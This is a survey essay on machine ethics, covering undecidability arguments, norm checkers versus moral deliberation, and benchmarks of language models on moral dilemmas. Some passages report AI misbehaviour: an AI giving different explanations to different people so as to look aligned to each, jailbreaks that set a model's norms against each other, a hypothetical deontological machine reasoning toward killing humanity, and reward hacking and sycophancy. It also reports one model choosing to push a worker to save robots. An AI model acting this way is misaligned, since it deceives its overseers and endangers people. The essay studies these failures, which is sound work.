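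Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This seems right if "perfect" means guaranteed to find the best action in every possible situation, but human nurses don't meet that standard either.

### The halting-problem argument

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) argues that machines that learn their moral principles from data cannot be moral agents. He relies on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Turing proved that no program can do this for every program and input. If one could, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, then does the opposite.

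Passamonti assumes that a moral agent must reach a timely decision in every situation. He imagines a military drone that is about to bomb an airbase when civilians gather near the target. The drone has to work out whether the strike still fits its commitments to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. If the calculation never ends, the drone never makes a new decision and bombs the base as planned. Passamonti argues that no "Moral Checking Machine" could tell beforehand whether the drone would reach a decision, because it would have to solve the halting problem. He concludes that the drone is not a moral agent.

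The theorem does not support this conclusion, because it rules out only a checker that works for all programs. People can still prove that a particular program stops. They can also make it stop by adding a timer that calls off the strike if the drone's program has not finished within half a second. Many learned systems do not need a timer, because an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations for each input.

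Passamonti also treats uncertainty about whether the drone will decide as a failure of the drone's agency, although an unpredictable agent can still make decisions. He claims a human operator would always decide, but people sometimes freeze.

A timer has a drawback. A drone that turns back because its time ran out does the right thing, but it lacks moral competence in that case because it has not judged that the civilians matter more than the aircraft.

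Passamonti leaves open whether his argument applies to machines with hand-written rules. An endless search is a more realistic danger in those machines, since a first-order theorem prover can run forever on an ordinary question. A timer stops that search too, so the halting problem is not a serious objection to either deliberation or derivability checks.

### Proving that a machine will always behave

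Rice's theorem is a related result about what programs do. Suppose a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others lack it. Then no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property. If being moral is such a property, a universal test for moral machines is impossible. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues used similar reasoning to argue that no general method can decide whether a machine will harm people.

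Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, replies that morality may also depend on how a machine reaches its outputs. He imagines an autonomous bus full of schoolchildren that has less than a second to choose between driving off a bluff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car full of elderly people. If it deliberates for too long, it goes over the edge whatever it would have decided. Fox therefore conjectures that every moral machine must answer within some time limit. Any program has slower versions that give the same outputs but miss the limit, so being moral would not depend on outputs alone, and Rice's theorem would not apply. He concludes that whether a universal test exists remains an open question.

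A time limit probably does not help much, however. Take any program P and build a robot controller that, when it receives an input of length n, runs P for n steps. If P has stopped by then, the controller does something terrible. If not, it copies a controller that everyone agrees is moral. The new controller always answers promptly, and it always behaves well exactly when P never stops. A test that could recognise well-behaved controllers would therefore solve the halting problem. (This assumes that inputs can be of any length and that the time limit leaves room to run P.)

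This difficulty affects both deliberating machines and norm checkers, but it arises only when a single test must work for every such program. Engineers can instead choose a program they can verify, as Dennis and colleagues did with the consequence engine. Norm checkers have an advantage here because a small checker is easier to verify than a large neural network whose actions it blocks.

### Standards that good answers cannot reveal

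Training on examples has a limit that more data cannot remove. *Axiomatic Choice and the Decision-Evaluation Paradox* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) describes a decision as (x, f, y), where x is the situation, f is the rule the agent uses and y is the outcome. A rule assigns one outcome to each situation, with no randomness. An axiom is any standard that divides decisions into those that obey it and those that violate it.

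The assistant in the earlier example accepts every refusal because its connection to the doctor's office is broken. If the risk is low today and accepting is right, its decision meets the standard "the outcome must be right in this situation". But the assistant fails the standard "the agent must use a rule that gives the right outcome in every situation", because it would also have accepted if the risk had been high.

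If each situation has one right outcome, both standards require the same outcomes everywhere. Abramowitz and Mattei point out that a model trained only on situations and outcomes can never distinguish such standards, even if the data cover every possible situation. The model might act correctly every time but still misjudge the assistant with the broken connection, because the data don't show which standard its trainers hold.

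The dispute about deliberation involves an even finer distinction, between programs that always produce the same outcomes. In this framework, such programs use the same rule, even if one weighs the patient's interests and the other looks up the answer in a table. Outcomes alone therefore cannot show that a system deliberates, or that a learned norm checker applies the intended norms for the intended reasons. Better approximation does not help, but information about how a system reaches its decisions might. Written norms at least let people read the rules.

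Trying to follow a norm about procedure can also violate it. Suppose a norm says that the assistant must use the rule "always accept" when the risk is low and the rule "always notify" when it is high. An assistant that tries to comply will accept at low risk and notify at high risk, so it is using neither rule and violates the norm every time. This is the Decision-Evaluation Paradox. Abramowitz and Mattei prove that it cannot arise for norms that apply only to the outcome in each situation, or only to the rule, so an ordinary norm checker avoids it.

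A more practical worry is that many explanations fit the same outcome. After accepting a low-risk refusal, the assistant could tell the patient that it always respects refusals and tell her doctor that it accepts them only when the risk is low. Both explanations fit what it did, and only its response to a high-risk refusal would show that at least one was false. Abramowitz and Mattei warn that an AI system could use such explanations to appear aligned with people who hold incompatible standards.

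### Ethical theories as ways to save effort

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, suggest that limits on computation help explain why there are several ethical theories. They describe moral reasoning by its breadth, which is how many people or groups and relationships an agent represents separately, and its depth, which is how many steps ahead it predicts. In their simplest model, an agent with breadth b and depth H must satisfy

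αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B

where B is its computing budget, α and β are positive constants, and p is at least 1. An agent that considers more people therefore cannot look as far ahead. If p is 1 and prediction accounts for most of the cost, doubling the breadth roughly halves the depth.

On this account, each theory is an efficient strategy for certain conditions. Act utilitarians consider many people and simply add up their welfare. Contractualists, who hold that an act must be justifiable to each person it affects, consider few people but follow the consequences for them a long way. Deontologists save effort by ruling out some options before comparing the rest. Agents who follow virtue ethics rely on dispositions learned earlier and make no predictions when acting.

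In one worked example, an online platform wants to reduce polarisation among five users: two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links the two groups. It can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. When the platform looks two steps ahead, sanctioning all three appears better, with a score of −0.088 against −0.297, because it reduces the extremists' influence on the moderates. But the connector's resentment gradually spreads, and when the platform looks ten steps ahead, sanctioning only the extremists is better, by −0.581 to −0.715. Over an unlimited future, the short-sighted choice produces about 0.32 units less welfare. A platform that treats the connector and the extremists as one group cannot sanction them separately, so it makes the same mistake however far ahead it looks.

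The example shows that a planner with the right values can choose badly if it looks too few steps ahead or groups people too coarsely. It does not show that deontology or contractualism is efficient, because the planner only maximises welfare. Kanwal and colleagues chose the breadth and depth for each theory themselves, and they call the results caricatures. The formula for the amount of computation needed is also an assumption.

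A deeper problem is that Kanwal and colleagues say they do not argue for any particular theory, but their definition of the ideal favours consequentialism. They define it as the greatest total welfare over time, with later welfare counting for less, so every other theory can only be an approximation to a form of consequentialism. Someone who thinks it would be wrong to lie to the patient, even for an agent with unlimited computing power, will not accept that her view is a shortcut to that ideal.

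The idea that people can do some of the thinking in advance does not depend on the definition. In the home-care case, the 15% threshold led to the same advice about notifying the doctor as the full calculation until the tablet became urgent. Limited resources are therefore a reason not to deliberate from scratch every time, and also a reason not to rely on fixed rules in unusual cases. A system could use a norm check for familiar cases and deliberate only about unfamiliar ones, if it can tell them apart.

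## Arguments over whether moral judgement can be left out

A norm checker with unlimited computing power would still need norms to check against and facts described in the terms those norms use. Many philosophers think choosing the norms and describing the facts takes moral judgement, so a derivability check only moves the judgement to that earlier stage. Defenders of the weak claim can accept this and reply that the judgement is better made there.

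### Moral judgement in the premises and the facts

The argument that moral judgement comes back in can be set out in four steps:

1. A derivability check reaches a verdict only from a norm base and from facts that someone or something has classified in its terms.
2. Choosing the norms takes moral judgement.
3. Deciding whether a term such as "serious harm" applies to a case often takes moral judgement too.
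4. So the verdict depends on moral judgement, even if the inference does not.

The weak derivability claim accepts step 2, since people supply the norms, and only the strong claim denies it. The dispute is mostly about step 3, and the best reply is that people can make these decisions in advance and in public. In the home-care case, the 10% threshold for "serious" is such a decision. Choosing 10% over 15% was a moral judgement, because at a 12% risk it determines whether the doctor learns something the patient wanted to keep private. But once people have chosen the number, applying it takes only an estimate of the risk and a comparison. They can publish it, patients can object to it, and it is the same for everyone. If a nurse instead decides at the bedside what counts as serious, nobody else may find out what standard she used.

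Drink-driving laws replace the question of whether someone is fit to drive with a limit on blood alcohol, which a device can check. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) gives an example of how this can put someone at risk. A couple have been drinking at home, an argument turns violent, and the woman tries to escape by car. The car's breathalyser detects the alcohol and stops the engine from starting. The device has classified her correctly, but the limit stands in for danger, and she is in more danger if she stays. The designers could add an emergency override, but drivers who were merely late would use it too.

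*Why ethics can't be compiled away*, a forum post, objects that when alignment work treats ethics as something to settle in advance, responsibility keeps falling on people and institutions later. Defenders of the weak claim may welcome this, since they want people to be responsible. The objection is stronger when those people cannot change the outcome, like the woman in the car.

How much people can settle in advance also depends on what the system is for. A committee could define every term needed by an assistant that reminds people to take their tablets, but nobody could do this for an assistant that helps with whatever its users bring up. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that machines that are both generally intelligent and good must make their own moral judgements. This seems right if "good" means acting well in cases nobody foresaw. An assistant could decline those cases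 instead, but it would then be less general.

### Whether anyone can write morality down

Deciding in advance works only if people can put what matters into rules. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that they can't, because however carefully someone writes rules for how to live, applying them mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy's explanation is that the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. Giving someone pleasure, for example, usually counts in an action's favour, but not if the person is enjoying someone else's pain. In the home-care case, a calm refusal usually deserves more trust than an agitated one. If the patient was in despair yesterday, though, her sudden calm may be a reason to worry.

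Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, applied this view to autonomous weapons. They argue that acting well in war takes moral judgement, that no set of rules captures moral judgement, and that a machine can only follow rules. They point out that defenders of moral theory also allow for judgement. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, wrote that rules of conduct "cannot be so framed as to require no exceptions". Kantians need judgement to formulate the maxim they will test, as Singh's example of John Doe showed.

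The weakest premise is that a machine can only follow rules. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post about the argument, explains that programmers give robots step-by-step instructions, so robots could have moral judgement only if it were reducible to a complete list of principles. This describes a norm checker well. A language model also runs on step-by-step instructions, but they specify arithmetic on a very large set of numbers, not moral principles. Such a model might learn from examples distinctions that nobody could write down. The argument is therefore stronger against derivability checks than against learned systems that try to deliberate, although Purves and colleagues directed it at autonomous weapons in general.

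Purves and colleagues have a second objection that applies even to a machine whose verdicts are always correct. They compare such a machine to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but isn't moved by the moral reasons behind them. In their view, the machine cannot act for the right reasons, and this counts strongly against letting it make life-or-death decisions. They allow that other considerations could outweigh this, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They also accept the awkward consequence that the objection applies to a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians, but not to an ordinary one that kills whoever steps on it. This suggests that acting for the right reasons matters less than they think, at least when lives depend on the verdict.

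### Rules that are unclear at the edges

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the more modest claim in 1961 that legal rules have an "open texture", meaning that they leave some cases unsettled. A rule against vehicles in the park clearly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle or a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that this happens because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in cases they never considered. Whoever rules on the toy car must decide how much quiet in the park is worth giving up for a child's fun.

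Hart thought that rules also have a core of clear cases, and a machine could presumably apply them there. MacIntosh (2016) considers the prospects for automating law both if it consists of unambiguous rules whose application is never controversial and if it does not. If Hart is right, the prospects are good for part of the law and poor for the rest. Schieman, who writes about autonomous weapons and the laws of war, is less hopeful. He argues that a machine would have difficulty following law because rules are of many kinds, their meaning varies, and applying one can require reasoning about many others. He adds that whoever applies a rule has to reconcile the result with similar past cases.

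The best reply to both McDowell and Hart combines defeasible rules with referral to a person. Defeasible rules do not require a complete list of exceptions at the start. If "accept a calm refusal" turns out to be wrong for patients who were recently in despair, someone can add a stronger rule for those patients. When the rules do not settle a case, the system refers it to a nurse.

This works when the program can detect that its rules don't settle a case, as it can when no verdict is derivable or two unranked rules conflict. But McDowell was also concerned with cases in which the rules give a clear answer that is wrong. Dennis and Fisher's smart-home controller derived a clear verdict that the evacuation was impermissible, so it would not have referred the fire to anyone. A separate program could flag unusual cases, but every case is unusual in some way. The program would need some way to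 tell which differences matter morally, or it would refer cases to the nurse because of irrelevant details such as the colour of the curtains.

McDowell's argument shows that any set of rules will sometimes go wrong, but not how often. Nurses also make mistakes, particularly at the end of a night shift. A hospital choosing between a norm checker and a tired nurse would need to compare their error rates, which it cannot learn from philosophical argument.

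### No agreed theory to simulate

To build a program that deliberates by simulating consequentialist or deontological reasoning, a designer has to pick an ethical theory, and philosophers do not agree on one. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite the philosopher Ryan Tonkens, who thinks this disagreement makes the whole project moot.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that people make moral decisions despite disagreement, and often have to. They also think people agree about more than the objection implies. All plausible moral theories forbid killing people for fun, and there is broad agreement on the rules of war and the main principles of medical ethics, the areas where researchers have come closest to building moral machines.

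Gabriel replies instead that the main task is to find a fair way of choosing principles for people who will go on disagreeing, and that this does not require identifying the true moral theory first. He considers three ways of doing this. One is to look for principles that people with different moral outlooks already share, perhaps human rights. Another is to ask which principles people would choose if they did not know their own position in society. The third is to combine people's views, for example by voting.

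The result of such a process would probably look more like a norm base than a moral theory. People can agree on a right to privacy while disagreeing about why anyone has it, and a norm checker needs only the right itself, not the reason for it. The lack of an agreed theory therefore seems to favour the weak claim, but only slightly, because people who agree that privacy and health both matter may still disagree about which comes first when a patient refuses a tablet. They may also disagree about which procedure is fair.

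In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad consider evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection shaped people's moral beliefs by their effects on survival and reproduction, whether or not the beliefs were true. If so, near-universal agreement on a moral belief is weak evidence that it is true. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach to alignment, the idea behind the automated parliament of Ouwerx and colleagues. Gabriel's procedures are less exposed to the problem, since they aim at fairness between people and do not require the chosen principles to be true.

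*Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) proposes not choosing a final morality at all. An AI system would spread its confidence over many value systems and revise it as new moral data arrived, using the principle of minimum relative entropy. This means changing the distribution as little as the data allow. Suppose a system gives 50% to utilitarianism, 30% to deontology and 20% to virtue ethics, and new data require it to raise deontology to 40%. The smallest change keeps the other two in their old ratio of 5 to 2, so they fall to about 43% and 17%. (These figures are invented.)

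The updating would take place within a constitution that protects both the institutions that moral philosophy needs in order to continue and a minimum level of welfare for existing beings that matter morally. A mistake in today's ethics therefore need not become permanent. But the welfare minimum is a moral premise, and so is any decision about what counts as moral data. People would have to settle both before the system could begin to learn.

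### Conflicts between norms that an attacker can exploit

Millière, in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, bases a case for moral reasoning on a practical failure. Developers train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but users can still get harmful answers by writing prompts that set these norms against each other. His argument is roughly as follows:

1. Most attacks on a model's safeguards exploit conflicts between its norms.
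2. People are generally better at resisting similar manipulation, because they can stop and consider which norm matters more in the situation.
3. Current training makes models more likely to respond safely to particular prompts, but does not give them a general ability to resolve such conflicts.
4. So current training cannot reliably prevent misuse, and the missing ability is normative reasoning.

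Suppose a visitor tells the home-care assistant that he is studying for a pharmacy exam and asks which of the patient's tablets would be dangerous if she took them together. The helpful response is to answer. A nurse might wonder why he needs to know about this patient's tablets in particular, but a model that has learned only to refuse requests that sound like poisoning might overlook that question.

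A fixed ranking of norms could resolve the conflict without any deliberation. In Drechsler and Plump's program, protecting life outranks truthfulness, and no story from a user can change the priority numbers. But a user could still get a dangerous request classified as endangering nobody, and the ranking would then not be applied. Millière's argument is therefore strongest against a norm checker that relies on a language model for its classifications, because an attacker's arguments can affect how the model classifies a request.

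Millière also reports that training models to reason explicitly before answering has not solved the problem and may have introduced new weaknesses. This makes his positive conclusion harder to support, because these models go through steps that resemble deliberation, and those steps were evidently not enough to protect them. Millière can reply that their reasoning is not genuine normative reasoning. He would then need some way to recognise the genuine kind other than by whether it resists attacks, or no failure could count against his view. His claim about what models can do is also empirical, so newer models could overturn it.

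### Whether to build moral machines at all

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think researchers should stop trying to give machines moral reasoning and make them safe instead. They examine and reject six reasons people have given for building "artificial moral agents", by which they mean robots that reason morally without a person's input at the time.

One reason given for building machines that reason about ethics is that they are inevitable, because robots will work in places such as hospitals, where moral questions arise. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in such a place without having a moral role. Their example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and estimates whether the caller is at risk of a heart attack. It gives the estimate to a human operator, who decides what to do. A therapy dog in a care home also needs to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects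 it to reason about ethics.

Another reason given for building moral reasoning into robots is that it would stop them from hurting people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that engineers prevent injuries from lift doors with a sensor, and from lawnmowers with a guard. If a robot is too complex to predict, people can restrict where they use it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also question the claim that moral reasoning would make robots more trustworthy, because they think it inconsistent to expect a machine to be unpredictable and also expect people to trust it. They doubt that machines could be better moral reasoners than people, because there is no agreed standard for judging this. Even if machines were better, people who relied on them might lose their own moral skills.

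They call for a moratorium on selling robots that are supposed to have ethical reasoning skills. It would probably cover many norm checkers too, since their designers often describe them as reasoning ethically.

Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only needs to be safe. They argue that safety is not enough in three kinds of case:

- The machine could prevent harm by acting. A safe robot will not push anyone into a river, but it may not rescue someone who falls in.
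- The machine has to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robotic triage nurse would.
- Safety conflicts with another value. A robot designed only for safety might try to make a patient take her medicine whenever she refused.

They add that a machine needs to make the moral judgement itself only when leaving it to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable. A self-driving car about to crash has no time to consult anyone, but the home-care assistant often does. So although the refused tablet is an example of the third kind of case, it may not need an artificial moral agent. An assistant that works like Corti, telling a nurse about the refusal and leaving the decision to her, might be enough if the patient has agreed to this.

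The dispute has limited relevance to norm checkers because Formosa and Ryan set a low bar for moral agency. They count a car as a simple moral agent if it swerves towards the smaller group of pedestrians because this maximises happiness, even though a programmer supplied its only moral principle. By this standard, a program that applies ranked duties to a patient's refusal is a moral agent too. Someone could accept all three of Formosa and Ryan's cases and still want people to weigh the moral considerations before the machine is switched on.

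Jenkins and Purves (2016) argue in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* that it will be difficult to program machines to make moral decisions reliably, whether or not the machines are conscious. If they are not conscious, they may lack capacities that people rely on in moral decisions, such as empathy. If they are, they may have moral standing, and it may be wrong to create them to do our bidding. Formosa and Ryan avoid much of this dilemma by concentrating on machines without consciousness. They think a conscious machine would have rights, but that this is a reason to treat it well, not a reason never to create it.

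### Whether a moral machine would be safe

A machine could follow a respectable moral theory and still be dangerous. D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that moral alignment and safety are separate properties. An abusive chatbot that can talk only to a few researchers is safe but not moral. A consequentialist system that would sacrifice many people for a large enough benefit is unsafe, even if it is moral by its own theory.

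Deontology looks more promising, because it limits harming people. D'Alessandro worries about moderate versions, which hold that the reasons against causing a harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing a similar benefit. Having a child creates someone who will experience both pain and pleasure. If causing pain counts as harming, and harming is permissible only when the benefits are far greater, then having children is wrong unless a typical life contains far more good than bad. The philosopher David Benatar argues on similar grounds that people should not have children, and he accepts that it would be better if humanity died out.

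In a related argument, the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill reach the even stranger conclusion that people should do as little as possible, if causing harm is much worse than allowing it and harms count for more than benefits. Many everyday actions slightly change when people conceive children, and therefore which people come to exist. Someone who drives to the shops thus helps to cause all the harms those people later suffer or inflict. Mogensen and MacAskill present this conclusion as a challenge to deontologists.

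A machine that accepted such arguments might just refuse to help anyone have children, or switch itself off. Most deontologists think each agent must avoid doing wrong itself, not that it must minimise wrongdoing by everyone. But some think an agent may, or even must, commit a smaller wrong now to prevent itself from committing larger ones later. D'Alessandro imagines a machine that expects people to use it to create perhaps 10²³ or more new beings. If the machine regards this as a wrong it will commit, killing the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive today could seem the lesser wrong.

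This requires the machine to accept a strong asymmetry between harms and benefits, regard its future versions' acts as its own, believe that it may kill now to avoid doing worse later, and have the power to kill everyone. A designer could block the argument at any of these points. D'Alessandro himself rejects the paralysis argument. He endorses the philosopher Unruh's reply that causing harm is no worse than allowing it if the action does not increase anyone's risk of being harmed.

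The general point does not depend on this scenario. If an ordinary person found that her favourite theory recommended human extinction, she would take this as evidence against the theory. D'Alessandro thinks we cannot rely on a machine to do the same. A machine that followed the recommendation would in effect repeat the smart home's mistake on a much larger scale.

He adds that our confidence in a machine's morality cannot exceed our confidence that four things are all true: the rules are right, the training instilled them, the machine applies them correctly, and the shortcuts it uses when it can't apply the rules directly are accurate. If each has a 90% chance and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. Since some catastrophes are irreversible, he recommends putting safety first when the risks are large enough.

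Machines that maximise good outcomes raise a matching worry. D'Alessandro discusses a thought experiment of Bostrom's in which hedonistic consequentialism is true and an AI could turn all human matter into something that produces as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom would prefer to reserve a small part of the universe for people, even if that reduced total value. The danger also exists on a smaller scale. As Gabriel points out, reinforcement learning resembles utilitarianism because both maximise a total, and designers usually have to settle for a measurable proxy for what they care about. Even if the proxy is almost right, the outcome that maximises it may be disastrous. One suggestion is to have the system treat the best few outcomes as equally good, so that it has less reason to push the proxy to an extreme.

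Designers could not make either kind of machine safe just by adding absolute prohibitions. Almost every action has some chance of causing serious harm, so a machine that may never risk harm could do almost nothing. Prohibiting only risks above a threshold avoids this problem, but it does not rank the prohibited actions, so it would not help a machine forced to choose between a thousand deaths and human extinction. A threshold applied to each action separately also lets small risks add up. Under the 10% rule, the home-care assistant could accept ten refusals that each carried an independent 9% risk of serious harm, although the chance of at least one serious harm would be about 61%.

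Norm checkers have this problem too, but a narrow scope can limit the damage. If the assistant may do only what it can prove permissible, and its norms permit only reminders, calls and doing nothing, it cannot derive permission to kill anyone, though it can still let a patient come to harm. Restricting a general-purpose machine in this way would stop it from being general-purpose.

### The same check with different premises

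Although the two sides disagree about moral reasoning, many of their programs work the same way. Singh's Kantian program starts with a maxim, an assumption about trust and the Formula of Universal Law, and proves that lying is prohibited. This is a derivability check whose norm base contains a deontological principle. The expected-value calculation is also a derivability check if its norm base contains the rule to choose the best expected outcome.

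| Approach | Moral premises | Where they come from | Facts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian test | The Formula of Universal Law | A philosophical theory | The maxim, and what would happen if everyone adopted it |
| Expected-value calculation | The rule about outcomes, and a value for each outcome | A philosophical theory, and whoever sets the values | The probability of each outcome |
| Default rules | Duties about privacy and notification, and their ranking | Law, a committee or the patient | Whether the risk is serious |
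| Gewirth's argument | Respect for the freedom and well-being of all agents | Supposedly, what any agent must accept | Who is an agent, and what affects their freedom and well-being |

The main difference is therefore the source of the premises. Someone who objects that a norm checker does no moral reasoning should say the same about Singh's program once a person has written the maxim. Someone who thinks Singh's program deliberates has little reason to deny that a program with default rules does too.

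Part of human deliberation falls outside this overlap. People revise their principles when the results seem wrong, and adjust their views about particular cases to fit principles they find convincing. The philosopher John Rawls called the goal of this process reflective equilibrium. A derivability check works only from premises to conclusions, so it cannot detect a wrong premise unless it already has a contrary judgement to compare with the result.

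In a 2026 paper on alignment, Shahaf turns a similar point into a requirement. She argues that moral judgement needs an authority whose standpoint is "not modally fixed by the commitments it assesses", meaning that an agent's commitments must not already determine how it will evaluate them. Shahaf calls this modal non-derivability and considers it necessary but not sufficient for aligned moral judgement. She argues that current alignment methods, including human feedback, training on a written constitution and debate between models, fail the requirement because a single training process produces both the commitments and the authority to assess them. She links this failure to several known problems, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designers wanted).

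Part of this is convincing, since the judgement that exposed the smart home's error did not come from the system's own norms. Shahaf's companion work on ethics likewise holds that conscience depends on keeping several layers of value in tension rather than reducing them to one.

But the requirement is ambiguous. If it means that the assessor's verdicts must not follow logically from the commitments, it is easy to meet. A second norm base written by different people would meet it, as would a list of cases that a committee had already judged. If it means that the assessor's standpoint must not come from the process that produced the commitments, it may be too demanding. A nurse can recognise a bad hospital rule even though the same training taught her the rules and much of her ability to criticise them. It is also doubtful that one missing standpoint explains so many different failures. The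 boat circled for points because its score was a poor measure of winning, and the designers could have fixed the score without giving the boat any way to assess its values.

Shahaf concludes that alignment has to be a property of an arrangement of people and machines, not of a model alone. This makes her view more compatible with the weak claim than it first appears. For example, a hospital could have an ethics committee review the assistant's decisions and change its norms, while the assistant only checks what follows from those norms. The committee would have the independent standpoint, but could use it only after someone had noticed a bad decision.

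## Experiments on how language models reason about moral cases

Researchers can test whether language models are as bad at resolving moral conflicts as Millière thinks. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one assess the models by their verdicts, and 52 compare those verdicts with a reference answer, such as the judgements of crowd workers or experts. Only 33 prompt the models for a justification, and 28 test whether a model's verdicts are consistent.

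A matching verdict is weak evidence of moral competence because it reveals little about a model's reasons. Asking the model for its reasons only partly helps, since it may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, 2026). Haas and colleagues (2026) call this the facsimile problem.

Suppose the home-care assistant runs on a language model. The patient refuses her tablet, and the model writes a thoughtful paragraph about her autonomy and her health, then recommends reminding her in an hour. A nurse who believed that reasoning would recommend the same thing if someone described the case in different words, and might call the doctor if the tablet were for a more dangerous condition. A model that has only learned what such paragraphs look like might do neither. One good answer can't distinguish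 between these possibilities, so researchers have to vary the case and see how the recommendation changes.

Most tests are also easier than real cases. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper that made a model pick out the morally relevant facts from unfiltered material, and three that tested whether a model can tell when it needs more information. In the home-care case, an assistant would have to notice that nobody has told it what the tablet is for.

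### Which kind of reasons models give

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 versions of one dilemma. A self-driving car's brakes fail, and the model must choose which of two people or groups to save. The groups vary in size, age, gender, fitness and social status. In half of the experiment the model reasoned before choosing, and in the other half it chose first and explained afterwards.

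Samway and colleagues read about 100 answers and listed 16 kinds of reason, eight consequentialist and eight deontological. The consequentialist reasons include saving the most lives, the most years of life, or the people who will contribute most in future. The deontological ones include treating everyone equally, choosing at random, obeying the law and protecting the vulnerable. The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model, to label every answer with the reasons it contained. The balance for a set of answers is the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones, so it runs from −1 (all deontological) to +1 (all consequentialist).

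| Average across models | Reasons first | Choice first |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of reasons, all cases | +0.05 | +0.23 |
| Balance in cases about age | +0.36 | +0.58 |
| Balance in cases about gender | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Score for saving the larger group (0 to 1) | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Samway and colleagues found that, on average, about 53% of the reasons models gave before choosing were consequentialist (a balance of +0.05), compared with about 62% afterwards. These averages support their conclusion that models shift towards consequentialist reasons after they choose, but not their conclusion that models favour deontological reasons beforehand.

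The last row of the table is odd because models that chose first talked more about outcomes but saved the larger group less often. Samway and colleagues suggest that these models chose by association, perhaps because of how their training data describe different kinds of people, and then used outcomes to justify the choice. Reasons given before a choice also correlated more strongly with it than reasons given afterward. This is some evidence that written deliberation influences the answer, although a correlation cannot show that the reasons caused the choice.

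The labels are debatable. Utilitarians also count everyone equally, and models that appealed to equality more often tended to save the larger group. The two families disagree most sharply about violating someone's rights for the sake of a better outcome, and choosing whom to save doesn't require a model to do that.

The balance also depended on the question. Every model gave more deontological reasons when the groups were the same size and more consequentialist ones when the sizes differed, and this difference was larger in more capable models. This is to be expected, since the number of lives cannot settle a choice between one person and another. It may therefore not be very useful to classify a model as a consequentialist or a deontologist.

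### Telling a model which norm comes first

Only 13 of the 69 papers covered in *Beyond Verdicts* tested whether a prompt can steer a model towards a different moral outlook. Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CORDA* by giving models a ranked list of norms. (The first author is not the Singh who wrote the Kantian program.) They used 90 dilemmas about runaway trolleys, medicine, scarce resources, animals, robots and violence between people. The ten models were small to medium-sized, with at most 26 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

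Each model first answered without guidance and then with one of four lists in the prompt. The "utility" list ranks minimising harm to humans first, then to animals, then to robots. The "dual-process" list adds a ban on directly harming each kind of being, and ranks that ban above minimising harm to the same kind. It is named after a psychological theory that people's moral judgements combine a quick aversion to direct harm with slower thinking about outcomes. The other two lists add the agent's self-preservation.

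A model's score on a list is a weighted average,

M = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where mᵢ, from 0 to 1, is how far the model's choices satisfy norm i, and wᵢ is the weight of that norm. If a model can only satisfy a norm or break it, three norms have the weights 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top norm costs more than breaking both of the others.

Without guidance, nine of the ten models scored highest on the dual-process list. Singh and colleagues call this a deontological default. When the prompt told models which list to follow, most scored between 0.87 and 0.99 on the dual-process list and between 0.72 and 0.93 on the utility list. But both findings compare scores on different lists, which Singh and colleagues warn against because some lists are easier to satisfy than others. For example, a model that always did nothing would break hardly any bans on direct harm. The scoring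 also treats a refusal to answer as doing nothing, and one model, GPT-OSS-20B, refused 19% of the time.

The choices in matched dilemmas are better evidence. All ten models pulled a lever to divert a trolley from five people towards one in more than 90% of runs. But in most runs, nine of the ten let the five die rather than push a man off a footbridge to save them, even when the utility list required pushing him. They were no more likely to throw someone out of a lifeboat or kill a healthy patient for organs.

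This pattern resembles the doctrine of double effect, because the man's death is the means of stopping the trolley, whereas the death on the other track is a side effect. A simple ban on killing would also rule out pulling the lever. Many people make the same distinction. Singh and colleagues suspect a cruder explanation, that safety training has taught the models to avoid answers that resemble harm. It also helps explain why these results look more deontological than those of Samway and colleagues, whose models never had to use physical force on anyone.

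CORDA comes close to testing a language model as a norm checker. The prompt supplies ranked norms and the consequences of each action, and the model only has to apply the ranking. Each model chose the wrong action both with and without the instructions in between 14.0% and 27.4% of the combinations of dilemma and list. In one of them, a fire threatens four prototype robots, and Command-R 7B can save them by pushing a maintenance worker off a ledge. Its list ranked minimising harm to humans first, but it chose to push the worker, explaining that the robots could rescue humans in future.

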